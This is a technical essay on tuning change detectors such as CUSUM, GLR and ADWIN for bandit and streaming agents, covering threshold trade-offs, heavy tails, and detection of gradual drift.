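Suppose a CUSUM test runs for T steps, during which the world changes N times. With a threshold of h, false alarms come about once every $e^h$ steps, so the run has about $Te^{-h}$ of them. Each one makes the agent relearn what it already knew, at a cost of C. After a real change, the alarm takes about h/D steps, and the agent loses L in each of them. The expected cost is

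$$T e^{-h}\,C + N\,\frac{h}{D}\,L.$$

The agent also has to relearn after each correct alarm, but that loss doesn't depend on h, so it doesn't affect the best threshold. The regret bound in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* has the same structure. It multiplies the number of changes and false alarms by the loss from relearning, then adds the losses from delays and forced pulls. In this bound, relearning takes up to about 4 log T/Δ² pulls of an arm that is worse than the best one by Δ. With T = 100,000 and Δ = 0.2, that is about 1,150 pulls and a loss of 230 units.

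Raising h slightly lowers the first term at a rate of $Te^{-h}C$ and raises the second at a rate of NL/D. The total is smallest when the two rates are equal, which gives

$$h = \ln\frac{TCD}{NL}.$$

For a run of 100,000 steps with 5 changes, C = 200, L = 0.5 and D = 0.125 (a shift of half a standard deviation), the best threshold is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, and the delay is about 110 steps.

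| Threshold h | Expected false alarms | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12.3 | 2,468 | 180 | 2,648 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 123 | 240 | 363 |
| 13.8 | 0.10 | 20 | 276 | 296 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 2 | 320 | 322 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

At the best threshold, false alarms cause a total loss of NL/D, whatever T and C are, and delays cause h times as much, so most of the loss comes from delay. The table also shows that setting the threshold too high does far less harm than setting it too low, because the loss from delay grows linearly as the threshold rises, while the loss from false alarms grows exponentially as it falls.

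If C doubles to 400, the best threshold rises by ln 2, or about 0.7, and the delay grows by less than 6 steps. Keeping the old threshold would lose 316 units instead of 310. Regret proofs allow for a false alarm that loses the whole run. Even then, with C = 100,000, the best threshold is only 20 and the delay is 160 steps.

The formula overestimates how often false alarms occur, because $e^h$ is only a lower bound on the average time between them. For normally distributed data and this shift, the true average is about 14 times higher by a standard approximation, so the best threshold would be about 11.2.

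### When the designer doesn't know N or D

The number of changes affects the threshold only through its logarithm. If the designer in the example guesses 1 change instead of 5, the threshold is 15.4 and the total cost is 312, which is 5% above the minimum. If the designer guesses 25, the threshold is 12.2 and the total cost is 344, which is 16% above the minimum. Guessing too few changes is therefore safer than guessing too many.

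D matters more, mostly because it sets the delay. Suppose the shift is half as large, so that D is 0.031, and the test is tuned to this smaller shift. The best threshold falls only from 13.8 to 12.4, but the delay grows from 110 steps to about 400 and the total loss from 296 to about 1,070. Keeping the threshold at 13.8 would give a loss of about 1,125, so knowing D in advance would reduce the loss by only about 5%.

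Some changes are too small to be worth a restart. With 5 changes in 100,000 steps, the average stable stretch lasts about 16,700 steps. If a change makes the agent lose 0.01 units per step, the agent loses about 167 units over such a stretch by ignoring it, but would lose 200 by relearning.

### Why there are more false alarms than planned

The formula assumes one test per step, independent observations and a known noise level. If any of these assumptions fails, false alarms can become many times more frequent.

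**Many streams.** A system that monitors 100 measurements at every step, and restarts when any of them raises an alarm, has up to 100 times as many false alarms. At a threshold of 13.8, that is up to 10 per run, for a loss of 2,000 units. Adding ln 100, or 4.6, to the threshold brings the loss back to 20 units but increases the delay from 110 to 147 steps. Bandit agents have fewer extra false alarms because each pull adds data to only one arm's test, while DARLING is more prone to them because, with 25 states, each observed step adds an entry to 26 histories.

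Suppose the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the designer assumed. The variance is then 1.44 times larger, and CUSUM has as many false alarms as if its threshold were 13.8/1.44, or 9.6. By the formula, the expected number of false alarms rises from 0.1 to 6.8, and the resulting loss rises from 20 to about 1,360 units. If the true standard deviation is 20% smaller than assumed, there are almost no false alarms, and the designer loses only about 80 units by not using a lower threshold. As with N, it is better to be cautious, which here means overestimating the noise.

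**Correlated observations.** If high rewards tend to follow one another, CUSUM gives a run of them too much weight as evidence of a change. When neighboring observations have a correlation of 0.5 that fades geometrically with distance, the noise in a long sum has three times the variance it would have with independent data. CUSUM then raises false alarms roughly as often as it would with a threshold of 4.6 on independent data. In the example, it would raise dozens of false alarms instead of 0.1.

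Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits*, study this problem in restless bandits, where each arm moves between states whether or not the agent pulls it, and its average reward depends on its state. An arm might be a radio channel that alternates between busy and free. A detector can mistake an ordinary move between states for a change in the arm itself.

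They use M-UCB's test with a wider window and a higher threshold. Both grow with the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before an arm's state no longer depends much on its starting state. They prove a regret bound that grows with the square root of the mixing time.

The settings used in the proof are too cautious for the simulations, which ran three arms for 100,000 steps with every change at least 0.3 in size. Even with a mixing time of 1, the formula gives a window of about 526,000 pulls per arm, compared with about 3,200 for independent rewards. A detector with a window longer than the whole run could never have raised an alarm, so the simulations must have used a much smaller one. In these simulations, detection and forced exploration added little to the base learner's regret, and regret grew much faster without a detector.

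A false alarm also adds forced pulls, because their algorithm explores most often just after a restart and less often over time. The number of forced pulls grows as the square root of the time since the last alarm, so a false alarm halfway through a stable stretch increases the total for that stretch by about 41%.

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. CUSUM for normal data adds a score that rises linearly with each observation, so one extreme value can raise an alarm by itself. With a shift of 0.5 and assumed noise of 1, a single observation about 28 units above the old mean takes the total past the alarm threshold of 13.8. This essentially never happens with normal data. In a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 1.5, about one observation in 170 is at least that far above the mean.

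*Catoni-Style Change Point Detection for Regret Minimization in Piecewise-Stationary Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for heavy-tailed data. For an observation X with mean μ, it requires only that the average of $|X-\mu|^{1+\epsilon}$ is at most a known v, for some known ε between 0 and 1. If ε is below 1, the variance can be infinite. The test estimates the mean in a way that makes each observation's influence grow only logarithmically with its distance from the center. With ε = 0.5 and a scale of 1, an observation 28 units away counts as about 4.9.

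The test starts a new confidence sequence at every observation and raises an alarm when two of them no longer overlap. The probability of a false alarm before a change is at most 14/T. The delay is of order

$$v^{1/\epsilon}\,\frac{\log T}{\delta^{(1+\epsilon)/\epsilon}},$$

where δ is the size of the change. When ε = 1, halving the change quadruples the delay, as in the earlier tests. When ε = 0.5, it multiplies the delay by eight.

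Genalti and colleagues compared their algorithm with M-UCB and a version of UCB that uses only recent data, on problems with three arms and 1,500 rounds. Their algorithm had the lowest average regret over 20 runs, with both normal and Pareto rewards. This may be weak evidence about the detector, though, because their theory requires at least 995 pulls of an arm before testing begins, and over 1,490 for the Pareto rewards they used. With those settings, the detector could hardly have raised an alarm in 1,500 rounds. They attribute the good result on normal rewards to the base learner, which uses a robust estimate of the mean.

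### Changes that need no restart

A detector can also cause a needless restart by correctly detecting a change that doesn't affect which action is best. Suppose the world changes 100 times in the example, but only 5 of the changes affect which action is best. If the agent restarts after each of the other 95, it loses 19,000 units to relearning, far more than the 296 it loses to delays and false alarms. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because a lasting change eventually triggers the detector at any threshold.

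*A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) gives two examples of changes that should not affect a good learner much. In one, an inferior arm changes but stays inferior. In the other, the best arm changes slightly and stays the best.

An agent can also use fewer pulls to look for changes by ignoring small ones in arms far from the best. If an arm is worse than the best by a gap of Δ, only a rise larger than Δ can make it the best. Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019), in *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm*, use this fact in AdSwitch, which tests discarded arms for changes of randomly chosen sizes, but only sizes of at least a fixed fraction of the arm's gap.

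To see how this balances the two costs, leave out constants and logarithms. At each step, AdSwitch starts a test for a change of size d with probability

$$d\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{KT}},$$

where ℓ is one more than the number of restarts so far. The test pulls the arm about 1/d² times and loses Δ each time. If d is at least Δ, the expected loss per arm per step is therefore at most $\sqrt{\ell/(KT)}$. Over K arms and T steps this adds up to at most $\sqrt{\ell KT}$. Looking for changes much smaller than the gap would cost much more, because the loss is proportional to Δ/d.

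The same probabilities limit the loss from delay. If a discarded arm improves by d, the agent waits $\sqrt{KT/\ell}/d$ steps on average for the right test to start, and loses less than d in each. With 2 arms, 100,000 steps and ℓ = 1, the average wait is about 1,100 steps for an improvement of 0.4 and 4,500 for one of 0.1, and the average loss is at most about 450 units in both cases. Large changes cause more loss per step, so AdSwitch tests for them more often, which is practical because each of these tests is short.

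Auer, Chen and colleagues (2019) emphasize in *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information* that the pulls in a test must be consecutive, whereas ordinary forced exploration spreads them out. They also report that unmodified AdSwitch has regret near the best possible under drift.

AdSwitch still reacts to some harmless changes. In the test Auer and colleagues define, a discarded arm triggers a restart when its average reward changes by more than a quarter of its gap, plus a margin for noise, so it can do so while still clearly inferior. Any detectable change in an arm still in play also triggers a restart. The regret bound therefore counts every change, harmless or not.

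### Restarting only when no arm is safe

Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, define which changes call for a restart. An arm stops being safe once its total loss compared with the best arm, over some interval from $s_1$ to $s_2$, reaches

$$\sqrt{K(s_2-s_1)}.$$

An arm becomes unsafe when playing it throughout some interval would lose at least about as much as learning from scratch over that interval. A significant shift happens when every arm has become unsafe since the last such shift. As long as one arm is still safe, the agent can keep playing it and lose little.

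Suppose that arm A has a mean of 0.6 and arm B has a mean of 0.5. B becomes unsafe after about 200 rounds, because 0.1 × 200 = √(2 × 200). If A then drops to 0.3, it loses 0.2 per round and becomes unsafe after 50 rounds. Both arms have then become unsafe, so a significant shift has happened. If A drops only to 0.45, it takes 800 rounds to become unsafe, and if it recovers sooner, no significant shift has happened. If both arms drop by 0.2 together, A is still the best arm and there is no significant shift, but a test on either mean would eventually raise an alarm.

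Their algorithm, META, therefore monitors the differences between arms instead of their means. It chooses at random among the remaining candidate arms and multiplies each reward by the number of candidates, which makes its estimates of the differences correct on average. When one arm has clearly beaten another over some interval, META drops the worse one. From time to time it replays all the arms for a while, in case a discarded one has improved. It restarts only when it has dropped every arm from its main list.

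Up to logarithmic factors, META's regret is of order $\sqrt{K(\tilde L+1)T}$, where $\tilde L$ is the number of significant shifts. This number is at most the number of times the best arm changes, which is at most the total number of changes. With 100 changes, 4 of them significant, the bound is about 4.5 times smaller than one that counts all 100. META doesn't need any of these numbers as input, and it also has a near-optimal bound under drift.

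The logarithmic factors are a serious drawback at ordinary scales. The main theorem includes a factor of log³T, which is about 1,500 for 100,000 rounds, so with two arms the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. Suk and Kpotufe also give a refined version in which the corresponding factor is about 30. If its unstated constant is 1, that bound would be about 13,000 units, which still limits the loss, but only loosely.

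### A threshold that changes over time

C and L can change during a run, so the best threshold can change too. An agent that has just restarted has little knowledge to lose, so a false alarm does less harm. Near the end of a run, the agent has little time to benefit from relearning, so an alarm is less useful. With C = 200 and L = 0.5, a restart is worthwhile only if at least 400 steps remain.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to streaming classification in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*. They argue that even a detector with no delay and no false alarms may not give the best accuracy, because reacting to a very small change can make the classifier forget useful knowledge. They also prove that no single threshold is best for every dataset, classifier and way of adapting.

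Their third theorem is weaker than they suggest. It proves that the best time-varying threshold is at least as good as the best fixed one, which must be true because a fixed threshold is a special case of a time-varying one. It doesn't show that an algorithm can find a better threshold as the data arrive.

Their algorithm learns the threshold by trying out different responses. When the detector's statistic crosses the threshold, the system runs three versions of the classifier side by side on the next few batches of data:

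- If the version that adapted to the previous batch does best, the alarm was probably late, so the system lowers the threshold to the statistic's previous value.
- The threshold stays the same if the winner is the version that adapted to the current batch.
- If the unchanged classifier does best, the alarm was probably false, and the system raises the threshold to just above the value that set it off.

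The winning version then takes over. The comparison takes up to three times the computation and needs labels to identify the best version.

On a dataset of airline flights, a detector called HDDM-W raised 36 alarms, and the classifier's accuracy was 48.64%. With the adjustable threshold, it raised 3 alarms and accuracy rose to 58.31%, one of the largest improvements in the tests. The classifier in that comparison learned from every batch. When the classifier trained only after an alarm, the threshold raised accuracy on the same data from 48.62% to 49.88%. Across the tests with naive Bayes, the threshold usually added a percentage point or two, but it sometimes lowered accuracy. For example, with a related detector, HDDM-A, and a classifier that trained only after alarms, accuracy on the airline data fell from 55.62% to 52.17%.

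### When one error is much worse than the other

The formula treats the two errors very differently when one of them becomes very costly. Suppose a restart means shutting down a factory, so that C is 1,000 times larger than in the example. The best threshold rises from 13.8 to 20.7, the delay from 110 to 166 steps, and the total cost only from 296 to about 435. Waiting 56 more steps is enough to protect against much costlier false alarms.

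Now suppose each step of delay is 1,000 times worse, as when a patient is receiving the wrong treatment. The best threshold falls to 6.9. The detector now raises about 100 false alarms per run, but the delay is still 55 steps, half of what it was. The total loss rises from 296 to about 158,000. No choice of threshold prevents most of this loss, because the detector needs time to gather evidence.

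A better signal helps much more. Averaging four independent sensors halves the noise, which makes D four times larger and cuts the delay from 55 steps to 17. The designer can also reduce L by switching the system to a cautious mode while the evidence is still weak.

An agent can do this with two thresholds. In the original example, suppose that a warning at h = 9 switches the agent to a mode that cuts its post-change loss from 0.5 to 0.1 per step, and that each false warning adds 1 unit to the total. The warning comes after 72 steps and the restart after 110, as before. The expected total falls from 296 to about 232, including 12 units for false warnings.

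## What can a detector see when change is gradual?

The delays in the previous section apply to abrupt changes. Under drift, the difference a detector looks for starts near zero and grows. The detection delay depends mainly on the reference the detector compares new data with. A fixed reference is a baseline that stays the same, such as an arm's mean during a stable period. A moving reference is a baseline the detector keeps updating from recent data, so it can follow the drift.

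### How evidence builds up against a fixed baseline

Suppose that a mean starts at a known baseline and then moves by r per step, and that the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. After i steps the mean is ri away from the baseline. That step's observation adds $(ri)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ on average to the log-likelihood ratio of drift against no change. Over n steps, the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(ri)^2}{2\sigma^2} \approx \frac{r^2n^3}{6\sigma^2}.$$

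After a jump, evidence grows in proportion to n, but under drift it grows as n³. It reaches the threshold h after about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{6h\sigma^2}{r^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

steps, when the mean has moved by

$$rn \approx (6h\sigma^2 r)^{1/3}.$$

The table shows both for σ = 1 and h = 9.2.

| Drift per step | Steps until the alarm | Shift at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82 | 0.82 |
| 0.001 | 380 | 0.38 |
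| 0.0001 | 1,770 | 0.18 |
| 0.000001 | 38,000 | 0.038 |

A detector catches slower drift later, but after the mean has moved less. If the drift is 1,000 times slower, the alarm takes 100 times as long, and the mean has moved a tenth as far by then. These are averages, and random variation can make the alarm about 60 steps earlier or later when the drift is 0.001.

A threshold of 9.2 is too low for the slowest drift in the table. It guarantees an average of only 10,000 steps between false alarms, so a false alarm may come long before the drift is detectable. Raising the threshold to 13.8 guarantees an average of a million steps and lengthens the detection delay from 38,000 steps to about 43,600, because the delay grows as the cube root of the threshold h.

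In the sliding version of the running example, arm A's mean stays at 0.6 for 10,000 rounds, then falls steadily to 0.3 over the next 10,000. If the rewards match their averages, a GLR test with δ = 0.01 raises its alarm after about 3,500 pulls of A during the slide. A's mean is then about 0.495, and it fell below B's mean of 0.5 only about 170 pulls earlier. The test can detect the slide this early because the 10,000 old rewards give it a nearly fixed baseline.

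The calculation above is one case of a general theorem. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, let the distribution keep changing after the change begins. They write g(n) for the total evidence that n observations provide on average, so g(n) is about $r^2n^3/(6\sigma^2)$ for linear drift. If false alarms must be at least 1/α steps apart on average, they prove that no detector can have a worst-case delay much below

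$$g^{-1}(\log(1/\alpha)),$$

the number of steps at which g reaches log(1/α). The result holds in the limit as false alarms become very rare. A version of CUSUM that knows how the distribution will change reaches this limit, and so does a GLR version that has to estimate the speed of the change, under some technical conditions.

A change that accelerates is easier to detect. In Liang and colleagues' main example, the mean grows exponentially, as case counts do early in an epidemic. If the mean starts at one standard deviation and grows by about 10% per step, the evidence reaches 9.2 after 13 steps. Making false alarms 10,000 times rarer adds only three steps. A change that fades is harder to detect. If the evidence per step shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the total grows only as log n, and the theorem no longer applies.

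The cube-root law also appears when the analyst looks for changes after collecting all the data. *Fast and Optimal Inference for Change Points in Piecewise Polynomials via Differencing* (2023) shows that the stretch of data needed to detect a jump is proportional to one over the square of the jump's size. For a change in slope, the stretch grows only as the cube root of one over the square of the change's size.

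### Detectors that expect a jump

The standard CUSUM and GLR tests assume that the mean jumps once and then stays constant. How much worse do they perform when the mean drifts instead?

A GLR test with a known baseline compares the average of the last w observations with the baseline, for every w. If the drift began n steps ago, that average is off by r(n − w/2), and the evidence is

$$\frac{w\,r^2(n-w/2)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

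The evidence is largest at w = 2n/3, where it equals $4r^2n^3/(27\sigma^2)$. This is eight ninths of the evidence available to a test that knows the slope, so with the same threshold the delay is only about 4% longer.

The GLR test does much worse at estimating when the change began. Its statistic is largest over the last two thirds of the drift, so the estimated change-point falls a third of the way in. With a drift of 0.001σ per step, the alarm comes after about 400 steps and the estimated change-point is around step 130. The observations since then average 0.26σ above the baseline, while the current mean is already 0.40σ above it. An agent that kept only the data from after the estimated change-point, as the earlier section on forgetting recommends for jumps, would start with an estimate that is already out of date.

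Some methods model the start of a drift directly. *Detecting Gradual Changes in Locally Stationary Processes* (2014) defines a measure of deviation that is zero as long as the data keep their original properties, and estimates when it starts to rise, without assuming a particular shape for the drift. *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) uses a Bayesian model in which change-points mark the beginning and end of each gradual change instead of jumps. In its tests, it detected change faster and more accurately than comparable change-point methods. The paper claims to be the first to deal explicitly with gradual change as the data arrive, but engineers had studied control charts under gradual change since the 1980s.

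CUSUM must be tuned for an expected jump size, and under drift this choice matters more than it does for a GLR test. The best choice is about $(2h\sigma^2r)^{1/3}$, which is 0.26σ for a drift of 0.001σ per step. With that choice, CUSUM is also only about 4% slower than a test that uses the true slope. But a CUSUM tuned for a jump of 0.5σ gains evidence on average only after the mean has moved by 0.25σ, which takes 250 steps at a drift of 0.001σ per step and 250,000 steps at 0.000001σ. Any earlier alarm depends partly on chance, though less so as the shift in the mean approaches 0.25σ.

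### Control charts under linear drift

Drift is common in factories. A cutting tool, for example, wears a little with each part it makes, so the parts slowly change in size. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) studied several charts under this kind of drift, including CUSUM, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), and the Shewhart chart with and without extra rules about runs of observations. The basic Shewhart chart judges each observation on its own.

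The Shewhart chart leaves most of the evidence unused. Suppose a designer sets it to detect a rise in the mean, with one false alarm per 10,000 steps. If the mean drifts up by 0.001σ per step, the chart takes about 900 steps to raise an alarm, more than twice as long as a test that adds up evidence. By then the mean has risen about 0.9σ.

Extra rules can help by responding to patterns, such as many observations in a row on the same side of the target. *Extending zone rules to detect process drift* (2009) simulated 613 such rules alongside the usual rule, which raises an alarm when an observation is more than three standard deviations from the target. The drift ranged from 0.03σ down to 0.0003σ per measurement. At 0.0003σ, even a test given the slope in advance takes about 850 measurements to detect the drift with h = 9.2, while the three-sigma rule alone gives a false alarm every 370 measurements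 on average. The chart already gives too many false alarms, so the extra rules have to make it more sensitive without adding many more.

The EWMA chart averages all past observations and gives older ones less weight:

$$Y_n = (1-\beta)Y_{n-1} + \beta X_n.$$

*Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (2022) defines the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart for a target of zero and noise of variance 1. The chart raises an alarm when the average $Y_n$ exceeds $b\sqrt{\beta/(2-\beta)}$, where b is the threshold in standard deviations of $Y_n$. The target stays fixed, but the average lags behind a drifting mean by (1 − β)/β steps. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the noise in the average from 0.23σ to 0.07σ but increases the lag from 9 steps to 99. The best β depends on the slope of the drift, and engineers have published tables of the best settings.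 *Adaptive EWMA procedures for monitoring processes subject to linear drifts* analyzes charts that change the weight according to the data, with tool wear as its example.

Simulations comparing EWMA, CUSUM, a generalized EWMA and two GLR charts found that a GLR chart designed for linear trends performed best overall when false alarms were very rare. At more ordinary false-alarm rates, the generalized EWMA also gave balanced protection against drifts of different speeds. The trend chart's advantage makes sense because it weights each observation correctly for a slope, but the calculation above suggests that a GLR test for jumps can perform nearly as well.

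Slope detection also works on real data when the slope is steep. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) applied it to daily case counts from the pandemic, using thresholds set for a 5% or 1% probability of a false alarm within a year. On one series, the statistic crossed both thresholds on 21 February, and the method dated the increase to six days earlier. On another, the alarm came on 26 February, about five days after the estimated start. A later wave took longer to detect, with an alarm in mid-July for an increase that the method dated to the last week of June. According to the paper, false alarms may be more common than calculated early in an epidemic, because the sample is small.

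### Comparing with a moving reference

Many detectors compare two recent windows of data instead of using a frozen baseline. Suppose each window contains 100 observations and the detector raises an alarm when the two averages differ by four standard errors. The standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/100}$, or about 0.14σ.

With a drift of 0.001σ per step, the centers of the windows are 100 steps apart, so their averages differ by 0.1σ. This difference is only 0.7 standard errors however long the drift continues, so the probability of an alarm at each check is about 0.05%. A detector with a fixed baseline would raise an alarm after about 380 steps, but this one may miss a 10σ change in the mean over 10,000 steps.

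The probability that the detector raises an alarm depends on how often it tests for change. If it tests once every 200 steps, so that each test uses fresh data, it runs 50 tests in 10,000 steps and has a 2.5% probability of raising any alarm. If it tests after every step, the probability rises to roughly 40%, by a standard approximation for overlapping windows. But testing after every step would also give about a 10% probability of a false alarm over the same period if nothing changed. A single alarm would also be weak evidence of a 10σ movement, since it would reflect a difference of about 0.6σ between two windows.

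At a drift of 0.01σ, by contrast, the windows differ by seven standard errors, and the detector almost always raises an alarm at its first full look. At 0.0001σ or slower, the probability of an alarm at each look is practically the same as with no drift at all, about 0.006%. So the detector has a speed limit. For windows of w observations, drift produces a difference of four standard errors only if it is at least

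$$\frac{4\sqrt2\,\sigma}{w^{3/2}}$$

per step. For w = 100 this is 0.0057σ. To detect a drift of 0.001σ reliably, each window needs more than 320 observations, and a drift of 0.000001σ takes more than 32,000. These lengths follow the same cube-root law as the delay with a fixed baseline, so a moving reference can detect slow drift if it moves slowly enough.

A detector with the shortest possible window, a single observation, subtracts each observation from the next. A steady slope gives these differences a constant mean of r, so an ordinary CUSUM can be run on them, but *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (2015) explains that this works poorly because r is small and differencing doubles the noise variance. In its example, an increase that is clear in the original data is almost invisible after differencing. A CUSUM that treated the differences as independent would need about 37 million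 steps to detect a drift of 0.001σ per step, compared with 380 for a test that uses the original data and a known baseline. The paper's method instead fits a separate slope to each sensor's original data.

A detector's reference can also move unintentionally. *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* points out that change-point models can miss slow change altogether when they estimate the model while testing it. New data pull the estimate along, so each observation looks normal relative to it. The Page-Hinkley test, which compares each observation with the running average of all the data, has a mild form of this problem. If drift begins after 10,000 stable observations, the running average barely moves during the first few hundred steps, but if drift begins with the first observation, the average follows at half the drift's speed. The gap between the observations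 and the average is then half as large and the evidence a quarter as large, so detection takes about 1.6 times as long.

### ADWIN under a steady slope

ADWIN has a moving reference, but it doesn't have to guess the right length. Its window grows until some split of it shows a difference. Suppose that a classifier's error rate rises by r per item and the window contains W items, all from the drifting period. Wherever ADWIN splits the window, the centers of the two parts are W/2 items apart, so their averages differ by rW/2. The limit for a cut is lowest at the middle, where m = W/4. Putting these into ADWIN's formula gives a cut when

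$$\frac{rW}{2} \ge \sqrt{\frac{2}{W}\ln\frac{4W}{\delta}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad W \ge 2\left(\frac{\ln(4W/\delta)}{r^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With δ = 0.002 and an error rate that rises by 0.0001 per item, W is about 2,300. The window stays near that length while the rise continues, because ADWIN drops only enough old items to remove the difference, and new items soon bring the difference back. ADWIN therefore keeps raising alarms. If the slope is 100 times gentler, the window grows to about 53,000 items before ADWIN starts cutting. Storing a window that long takes little memory, because ADWIN needs only on the order of a hundred grouped totals.

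A long stable period before the drift makes the first alarm come sooner. If the error rate stays constant for a million items and then rises by 0.0001 per item, ADWIN makes its first cut about 1,500 items into the rise, because the old items act as a fixed baseline. As the drift continues, ADWIN discards those items and its window settles at 2,300.

During the drift, ADWIN's estimate of the error rate lags the true rate by rW/2 because it is an average over the window. At a slope of 0.0001, the lag is 11.5 percentage points, so when the true error rate reaches 30%, the estimate is about 18.5%. At a slope of 0.000001, the lag is only about 2.6 points. ADWIN's alarms are based on differences within the current window, so a system that needs to know how far the error rate has moved since deployment has to store the original rate separately.

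### What spoils a fixed reference

A detector that compares new data with a fixed reference will eventually detect any steady drift, as long as the reference is correct, remains relevant and can be compared with enough data, but any of these conditions can fail.

**Estimated baselines.** A designer usually has to estimate the baseline from M observations, which leaves an error of about σ/√M. If a test treats the estimate as exact, this error has the same effect as a permanent shift, and the evidence for that shift grows by 1/(2M) per step. With M = 1,000 and a threshold of h = 9.2, a GLR test would raise a false alarm after about 18,400 steps, well before the roughly 38,000 steps it needs to detect a drift of 0.000001σ per step. Detecting such slow drift therefore requires a baseline estimated from tens of thousands of observations.

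Replacing known values with estimates can drastically change a CUSUM's false-alarm rate. One remedy is to chart how far each new observation is from what the earlier ones predict. This restores the expected false-alarm rate, but the predictions come from the monitored data, so they follow the drift as a moving reference does.

Legitimate changes, such as a factory switching to a new material or a company launching a product for different customers, can make the old baseline obsolete. The operator then has to set a new one, or the detector will keep raising alarms. But each new baseline includes any drift that has built up since the last one. Suppose the mean drifts by 0.001σ per step and the operator resets the baseline every 200 steps, about half the normal detection delay. The evidence reaches only 1.3 before each reset, about a seventh of the alarm threshold. The baseline shifts by 0.2σ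 at each reset, and after 50 resets the mean has moved by 10σ. The detector can miss this drift even if the operator measures every new baseline perfectly.

Page's recursion lets CUSUM store a single number, but Liang and colleagues show that the recursion fails when the change grows over time, because a starting point that looked unlikely can become the best one later. In their example, the mean grows exponentially after the change and the first three observations are 1, 0 and 10. After the second observation, the best estimate is that the change began at step 2. After the third, the best estimate moves to step 1, because an earlier start predicts a larger value at step 3. The detector therefore has to keep past observations and rescore every possible starting point, which Liang and colleagues limit to a window of recent data.

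The optimality result requires a window at least as long as the best possible delay, which is 38,000 observations at a drift of 0.000001σ per step. If a detector keeps only 100 observations and compares them with a frozen baseline, the evidence reaches 9.2 on average only when the mean has moved by about 0.43σ. That takes 430,000 steps, although noise would often trigger the alarm sooner. A short memory therefore lets more drift accumulate before the alarm if the baseline is fixed, and can let drift continue undetected indefinitely if the baseline moves.

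The opposite problem is that a detector with a fixed reference eventually reacts to drift too small to matter, because almost any real process will differ from its starting point after long enough. *Gradual changes in functional time series* (2024) makes a related point about data in which each observation is a whole curve, such as a day's temperatures. If the average curve changes continuously, there is no "before" and "after" to compare, so the usual test of whether two means are equal makes no sense. The paper instead tests for a deviation from a benchmark, which can be the average curve at the start or the average over some past period.

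In *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, Bastian and Dette (2025) test whether a gradually changing mean deviates from its average over an earlier period by more than a threshold of practical significance. They say earlier tests of this kind had low power, required the user to choose how much to smooth the data, and assumed that the mean changes smoothly. Their method avoids these problems, and they report that it performs well on simulated and real data.

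If the designer sets a tolerance that accepts any shift up to 0.2σ, evidence builds up only from the part of the shift beyond 0.2σ, which grows just as a new drift would. At 0.001σ per step, the mean leaves the accepted range after 200 steps and the alarm comes about 380 steps later. At 0.000001σ per step, the mean takes 200,000 steps to leave the range and the alarm comes another 38,000 steps later, when the shift is about 0.24σ. The tolerance also absorbs small errors in the baseline. An error of 0.03σ, typical of a baseline from 1,000 observations, can no longer set off an alarm by itself, though it makes the real limit 0.17σ in one direction and 0.23σ in the other.

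## Does drift too slow to detect defeat safeguards that wait for an alarm?

A detector that compares two recent windows can miss a slow drift for as long as it lasts. This suggests an argument against any safeguard that relies on alarms:

1. The safeguard acts only when a detector raises an alarm.
2. If the world drifts slowly enough, the detector raises no alarm.
3. Drift that raises no alarm can add up to any amount.
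4. The world can therefore move arbitrarily far from what the agent has learned without the safeguard ever acting.

Whether the argument holds depends on the detector and on whether the designer cares about average reward over a long run or about a limit the system must never cross.

### When slow drift escapes a detector

Take a test that adds up evidence against a fixed, accurate baseline. If a mean drifts by r per step for n steps, the evidence averages r²n³/(6σ²), as the previous section showed. The drift gets through a run of T steps only if the evidence is still below the threshold h at the end, which limits the total movement to

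$$rT < \sigma\sqrt{\frac{6h}{T}}.$$

With h = 13.8, this limit is about 0.09σ for a run of 10,000 steps and a tenth of that for a run 100 times as long. Noise can delay an individual alarm, but the typical movement stays within the limit. Such a detector misses slow drift only while the total movement is small, so undetected drift cannot grow indefinitely.

Drift too slow to detect defeats safeguards that wait for an alarm if the detector's reference moves, as when the detector compares neighboring windows or an operator resets the baseline too often. It also defeats them if the detector has no data on what is drifting, such as an arm that the agent has stopped pulling.

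An agent's running mean still follows the drift between alarms, though slowly. A false alarm also makes the agent learn the current values from scratch.

### What slow drift costs on average

Besbes and colleagues express how much reward an agent must lose to drift in terms of the variation budget V, the total amount by which mean rewards may move over the run. Their algorithm, Rexp3, has no detector and restarts a standard bandit algorithm every Δ rounds, regardless of the data. Its regret has two parts.

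Part of the loss comes from relearning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bandit algorithm loses about √(KΔ) in each block compared with the block's best single arm. Over T/Δ blocks, this adds up to T√(K/Δ).

The other part comes from drift within a block, because the block's best single arm may not be the best at every moment. If no mean moves by more than $V_j$ during block j, the best single arm is never more than $2V_j$ behind the leader, because an arm that was further ahead at any moment would stay ahead for the whole block and would itself be the best single arm. The loss is therefore at most $2V_j\Delta$ in each block and 2VΔ over the run.

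The sum T√(K/Δ) + 2VΔ is of the smallest possible order when the two parts are about equal, at

$$\Delta = K^{1/3}\left(\frac{T}{V}\right)^{2/3},$$

and the regret is then of order $K^{1/3}V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

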